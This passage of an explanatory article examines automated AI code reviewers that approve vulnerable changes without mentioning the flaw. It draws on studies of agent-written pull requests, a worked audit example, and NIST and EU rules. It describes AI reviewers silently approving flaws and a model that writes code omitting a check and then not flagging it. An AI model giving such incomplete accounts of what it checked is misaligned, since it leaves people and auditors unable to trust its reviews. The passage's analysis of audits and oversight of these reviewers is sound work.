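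The researchers then moved the annotations to the newest version of PHP and ran the fuzzer for four months. It found 41 previously unknown bugs. PHP's maintainers confirmed all of them and fixed 27. The paper reports no run of the same length without annotations, so an ordinary fuzzer might have found some of the 41 too. The paper's full list contains 46 bugs. Many are failed assertions, in which the program stops because one of its internal checks fails, and an attacker can't necessarily exploit such a failure.

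Luu and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, select the comments and place the annotations. On the older comments, this led to 47 crashes, compared with the researcher's 31, but the team fuzzed 99 versions this time, so the fuzzer ran almost three times as long. On 965 comments from late 2025, the automated method found 30 crashes and the standard fuzzer found 11. Only two of the 30 were previously unknown bugs.

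These comparisons show that the annotations helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the comments, because the researchers did not try placing annotations in functions chosen without using the comments. The comments also came from PHP's developers, and an automated reviewer's might be more or less useful. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss the invoice flaw, since the page works normally when it shows a customer someone else's invoice. A tester has to write a specific check for that flaw, and can learn what to check from a reviewer's mention of it.

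### What silence costs in 10,000 changes

Suppose an automated reviewer reads 10,000 changes, 200 of them vulnerable. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Vulnerable | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 140 | 980 | 1,120 |
| Approved with a security concern | 12 | 441 | 453 |
| Approved without one | 48 | 8,379 | 8,427 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The reviewer names the flaw in 12 of the 60 vulnerable changes it approves, a mention rate of 20%. This rate is generous, since in tests of CodeRabbit and Codex, the few non-blocking reviews never named the target flaw. The reviewer also raises false concerns in 441 of the 8,820 clean changes it approves, or 5%.

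If the security team reads all 453 approvals with a concern, it finds 12 flaws, about four times as many as it would expect to find in 453 approvals drawn at random (453 × 60 / 8,880, or about three). The advantage over random sampling would disappear if the reviewer raised false concerns in 20% of the clean changes it approved. The team would then have to read 1,776 approvals to find the same 12 flaws, and it would expect to find 12 in a random sample of that size.

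The other 48 flaws are among the 8,427 approvals without a concern, about one in every 176. The checker would need to draw about 525 of these approvals at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one flaw, since (1 − 48/8,427)⁵²⁵ ≈ 0.05. (The exact number is closer to 510, because the formula allows for drawing the same approval twice.) A sample of 525 contains three flaws on average, so about 45 remain in the code even if the checker spots every flaw in the sample.

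Checking a comment is also quicker than checking an approval with no indication of where to look. If a comment takes five minutes to check and an approval takes 20, the team spends 38 hours on the 453 comments and finds 12 flaws, then spends 175 hours on the random sample and finds three.

People who check approvals miss flaws too. If the checker recognises only half of the flaws they read, checking a sample of 525 gives about a 78% chance of finding one, and the team needs to check about 1,050 approvals to bring the chance back to 95%. These figures assume that the checker misses flaws at random. If 36 of the 48 flaws are missing permission checks and the checker never notices that kind, they will find at most 12 flaws even if they read all 8,427 approvals.

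An audit that finds nothing gives limited reassurance. The approvals may contain few flaws, or the checker and the automated reviewer may miss the same ones.

### Which weaknesses enter through AI-written pull requests?

The changes under review increasingly come from AI systems too. Several studies have examined coding agents, which write changes and submit them as pull requests. Most of these studies show which changes projects accepted, but provide little information about whether a reviewer had noticed a flaw.

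*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* used the static analyser Semgrep to look for new problems in 675 pull requests in which agents did security-related work. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Agent | Merged requests with a finding | Rejected requests with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5 of 22 | 1 of 9 |
| GitHub Copilot | 13 of 110 | 15 of 103 |
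| Cursor | 3 of 27 | 3 of 15 |
| Devin | 15 of 74 | 10 of 76 |
| OpenAI Codex | 15 of 121 | 0 of 16 |
| All | 51 of 354 (14%) | 29 of 219 (13%) |

Projects merged 64% of the closed requests that had a Semgrep finding and 61% of those that had none, so a finding made almost no difference. In the merged requests, Semgrep flagged path traversal most often, at least 57 times. It also flagged cross-site scripting at least 18 times and unsafe reflection, in which outside input can determine which code a program loads, at least 14 times. These counts are minimums because the paper lists only the three most common weaknesses for each agent.

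A static analyser can raise false alarms, so some of the 51 merged requests with a finding were probably harmless. If most of the findings were false alarms, reviewers were right to disregard them. Some of the other 303 requests may have contained flaws that Semgrep missed.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied "silent" pull requests from AI agents, which attract no comments or discussion. It similarly found that their effect on security did not influence whether projects accepted them. The project's total number of vulnerabilities stayed the same in 98.5% of cases, although that would include any request that fixed one flaw and introduced another.

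AI-written code may not have more security flaws than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched pull requests for eight kinds of risky pattern, such as passwords written directly into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the AI agents' requests and 4.6% of those by people working on the same projects. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its requests were several times longer than the other agents'. The search could not detect flaws that depend on context, such as missing ownership checks.

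Those flaws may be the more common problem in AI-written code. Theori, a security company, had models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 28 applications and scanned them for vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, SQL injection and cross-site scripting barely appeared. Flaws that let users reach data beyond their permissions, like the invoice flaw, made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in a large one. These shares don't show how many such flaws each application had, but they suggest that models can get a simple ownership check right and still fail to apply a rule consistently across hundreds of pages.

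### What reviewers said about them

Most AI-written changes may have no review to read. Codex opened 21,799 pull requests in Kraishan's data, and projects merged 18,004 of them. Only 5.4% of the 21,799 had a review record, so at least 93% of the merged requests had none. Someone may still have read the code, since developers often start Codex themselves and can look at its work before it opens a pull request. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research that similarly found that many pull requests by agents received no human review and that people guided the agents more often than they inspected the code.

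Security-related changes got more attention than others. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 of them among the agents' pull requests. These requests drew an average of 2.5 comments each, compared with 1.0 for other requests, and took a median of nearly four hours to close, compared with about seven minutes.

Projects also merged a smaller share of the security-related requests, 61.5% compared with 77.3%, but this was mostly because those requests were larger. Among small and medium-sized requests, the merge rates were nearly the same. Size could also explain part of the difference in comments.

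Siddiq and colleagues counted the comments but did not analyse their content. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study by Haider and Zimmermann that did, using 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 agent-written requests. Security was a recurring theme, along with documentation, style and testing. A count of themes doesn't show whether a reviewer identified a real flaw, or whether the project then merged it.

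For 38.8% of the rejected requests in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, nobody gave a reason, and another 12.3% closed after inactivity. The study does not report what reviewers wrote about the 51 merged requests with a Semgrep finding, so we can't tell how many of those were reported approvals.

In *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*, Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) plan to compare Semgrep's findings in the code with what people and automated accounts write about security. This should help show how often a warning corresponds to a detectable problem. But they intend to scan only pull requests that mention security, so their study will miss flaws in the rest.

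Three of these studies (Kraishan's, Siddiq and colleagues', and *Insights*) use the same 33,596 agent-written requests, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The requests also predate August 2025, and the agents have changed a great deal since.

### Disclosure, audits and second reviewers

An organisation could require its automated reviewer to report every security concern it has not ruled out. This would reveal flaws that the reviewer found but left out because of a severity threshold or a limit on comments, but not flaws it never recognised, which are probably the majority.

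Disclosure also produces more false concerns, and the 10,000-change example shows how quickly these make comments useless as a guide. A sensible compromise is to post the stronger concerns on the pull request and log the weaker ones for auditors. The reviewer should also list the files it did not examine, which takes almost no time to read and prevents readers from mistaking a skipped file for a clean one.

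Some projects already have rules for AI-written code. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough*, these rules generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure and human involvement. Projects with such policies have more disclosure and longer review discussions. The policies may not be the cause, since projects that adopt them may already have been more careful, but the association suggests that contributors don't simply ignore the rules.

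Audits of approvals can reveal flaws that the reviewer never recognised, but they are mainly useful for measuring the problem. A random sample lets a team estimate how many flaws its reviewer approves without comment on the team's own code and with its own settings. The team can find more flaws for the same effort by sampling more heavily where flaws are likely or would do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,427 approvals without a concern affect logins, payments or customer records, and these contain 30 of the 48 flaws. A random sample of about 100 of them would have a 95% chance of including a flaw, while a sample from the whole set would need 525 approvals for the same chance.

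The auditor should examine the code before reading the automated review, because someone who has just read "clear and well tested" may look less carefully. The team should also mix in a few changes with known flaws to measure how many the auditor misses.

A second automated reviewer can search every approval and leave the team less to read. Suppose it reads the 8,427 approvals without a concern, reports half of the 48 flaws in them and raises false concerns about 5% of the clean changes. The team then reads 443 more comments and finds 24 more flaws, compared with the three it could expect to find by checking 525 random approvals. But half is probably optimistic, because the first reviewer has already caught the easier flaws.

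When one good model misses a flaw, another can often find it. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on their 265 changes. The weakest identified 32.5% of the flaws and the strongest 78.1%, so the strongest missed about 58. The other seven models together found 35 of those 58. However, a team that runs eight models also has eight sets of comments to read.

All eight models missed the remaining 23 flaws. Four of the models, from four different companies, each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If their misses were unrelated, only about one of the 265 flaws would have escaped all four (0.25⁴ × 265). At least 23 did, so models from different companies miss many of the same flaws. Some of the 23 may have been very hard to recognise from the code, or the judge model may have rejected a correct finding.

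In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong mechanism. Such a comment could lead a careful person to the real flaw, but someone in a hurry could fix something else and leave the flaw in place.

A specialised security tool is not always a better second reviewer. In the same tests, the share of flaws found was 8.3 percentage points lower with OpenAI's Codex Security plugin than with the same model in ordinary Codex, mostly because of cases where the plugin reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code system raised the share by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more findings to read.

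Human review of sensitive code is the most expensive option per change. Its main advantage is that people may know things that aren't in the code, such as which employees are supposed to see customers' invoices. But people miss these flaws too, as the Chromium OS reviews showed. Reviewers find more security problems when asked to look for them, so a required human approval is more useful if it comes with a specific question, such as who can reach this data and where the code checks that.

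### Relying on automated review at this volume

The strongest reason to rely on automated review is that many changes would otherwise get no review at all. Kraishan concludes that human attention is becoming the bottleneck, and AI-generated code seems to need more of that attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

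Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that there is "no option except to use automated review tools" for line-by-line checking. He would have people handle threat models, which describe who might attack a system and how, and decisions about overall design. Theori sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about volume doesn't depend on that. In the 10,000-change example, the reviewer blocks 140 of the 200 vulnerable changes. A project with no other review would be much safer with it, despite the 48 silent approvals.

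Automated tools can also reduce the amount of reading they create. Theori's scans of its 28 applications produced 8,827 detections. The company merged the duplicates, tried to build a working attack for each of the rest, and was left with 434 that it could vouch for. Requiring a working attack may discard real flaws that are hard to demonstrate, so teams that use this method should keep the discarded findings for their audits.

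The case against automated approval is strongest where it replaces a person who would have read the code. If a project requires two approvals and lets Copilot supply one, it loses a human reader on every change. Whether this makes the project safer depends on which flaws that person would have caught that Copilot misses, and the published tests don't measure this.

Automated reviewers can also repeat the same mistake across many projects. A person who never checks who owns a record affects only the projects they review, but a widely used model with the same weakness affects thousands. If the same model also wrote the code, it may leave out the check and then fail to flag the omission in review.

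It seems reasonable to let automated reviewers comment on every change and block any of them, but to be much more selective about which changes they can approve for merging. Such an approval is easier to justify for a change to documentation than for a change to code that handles customer records. A team that wants to rely on approvals more widely should first audit those its reviewer has already given, since the published mention rates come from small tests whose code may not resemble its own.

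### What NIST and the EU require

The Secure Software Development Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for software producers. NIST published version 1.1 in February 2022 and a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. Under practice PW.7 in version 1.1, organisations should review or analyse their code for vulnerabilities, then record and triage every issue they find, with recommended fixes, in the system where the development team tracks its work. One of the practice's examples is using review tools that document discussions and other feedback.

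An organisation that follows this guidance would record the warning about the invoice page even if it approved the change. The framework allows an organisation to approve a flaw after assessing the risk and accepting it. But the duty to record covers only discovered issues, so it would not reveal a flaw that the reviewer never recognised. People could also disagree about whether it covers a suspicion that the reviewer raised internally and then dropped.

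The EU's Cyber Resilience Act legally binds manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

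From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also make products available without known exploitable vulnerabilities, based on a risk assessment. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions, so a flaw that nobody could reach in practice would not count. Manufacturers must also test and review their products regularly, remedy vulnerabilities without delay and document any they learn of. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

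Suppose a company sells shop software that includes the invoice page. If an automated reviewer named the flaw and the company shipped the page anyway, the comment would be strong evidence that the vulnerability was known. If the review did not mention the flaw, the company could more plausibly argue that it did not know. The Act does not specify whether a manufacturer is aware of a vulnerability that appears only in an automated comment no employee has read.

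This could discourage companies from mentioning flaws in writing. A cautious company might raise its reviewer's severity threshold, delete the logs of rejected findings or move discussions of doubtful flaws into private calls. Each step would reduce the written evidence against the company but also make the flaws harder to fix.

Other parts of the rules have the opposite effect. A company that must show that it reviews its products and handles vulnerabilities needs records. A comment followed by a reasoned decision, such as "only staff can reach this page until March, and the ownership check is due in February", shows that someone assessed the risk and planned a fix. The duty to report active exploitation applies whether or not a reviewer mentioned the flaw.

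Which effect is stronger will probably depend on how regulators treat companies that recorded a flaw and handled it responsibly. If regulators punish those companies more harshly than ones that kept no records, companies will have a reason to prefer reviewers that don't report the flaws they approve. Regulators could counter this by asking for evidence that is hard to produce without looking for flaws, such as the results of random audits of approved changes. They could also treat deleting review logs as a failing in itself.
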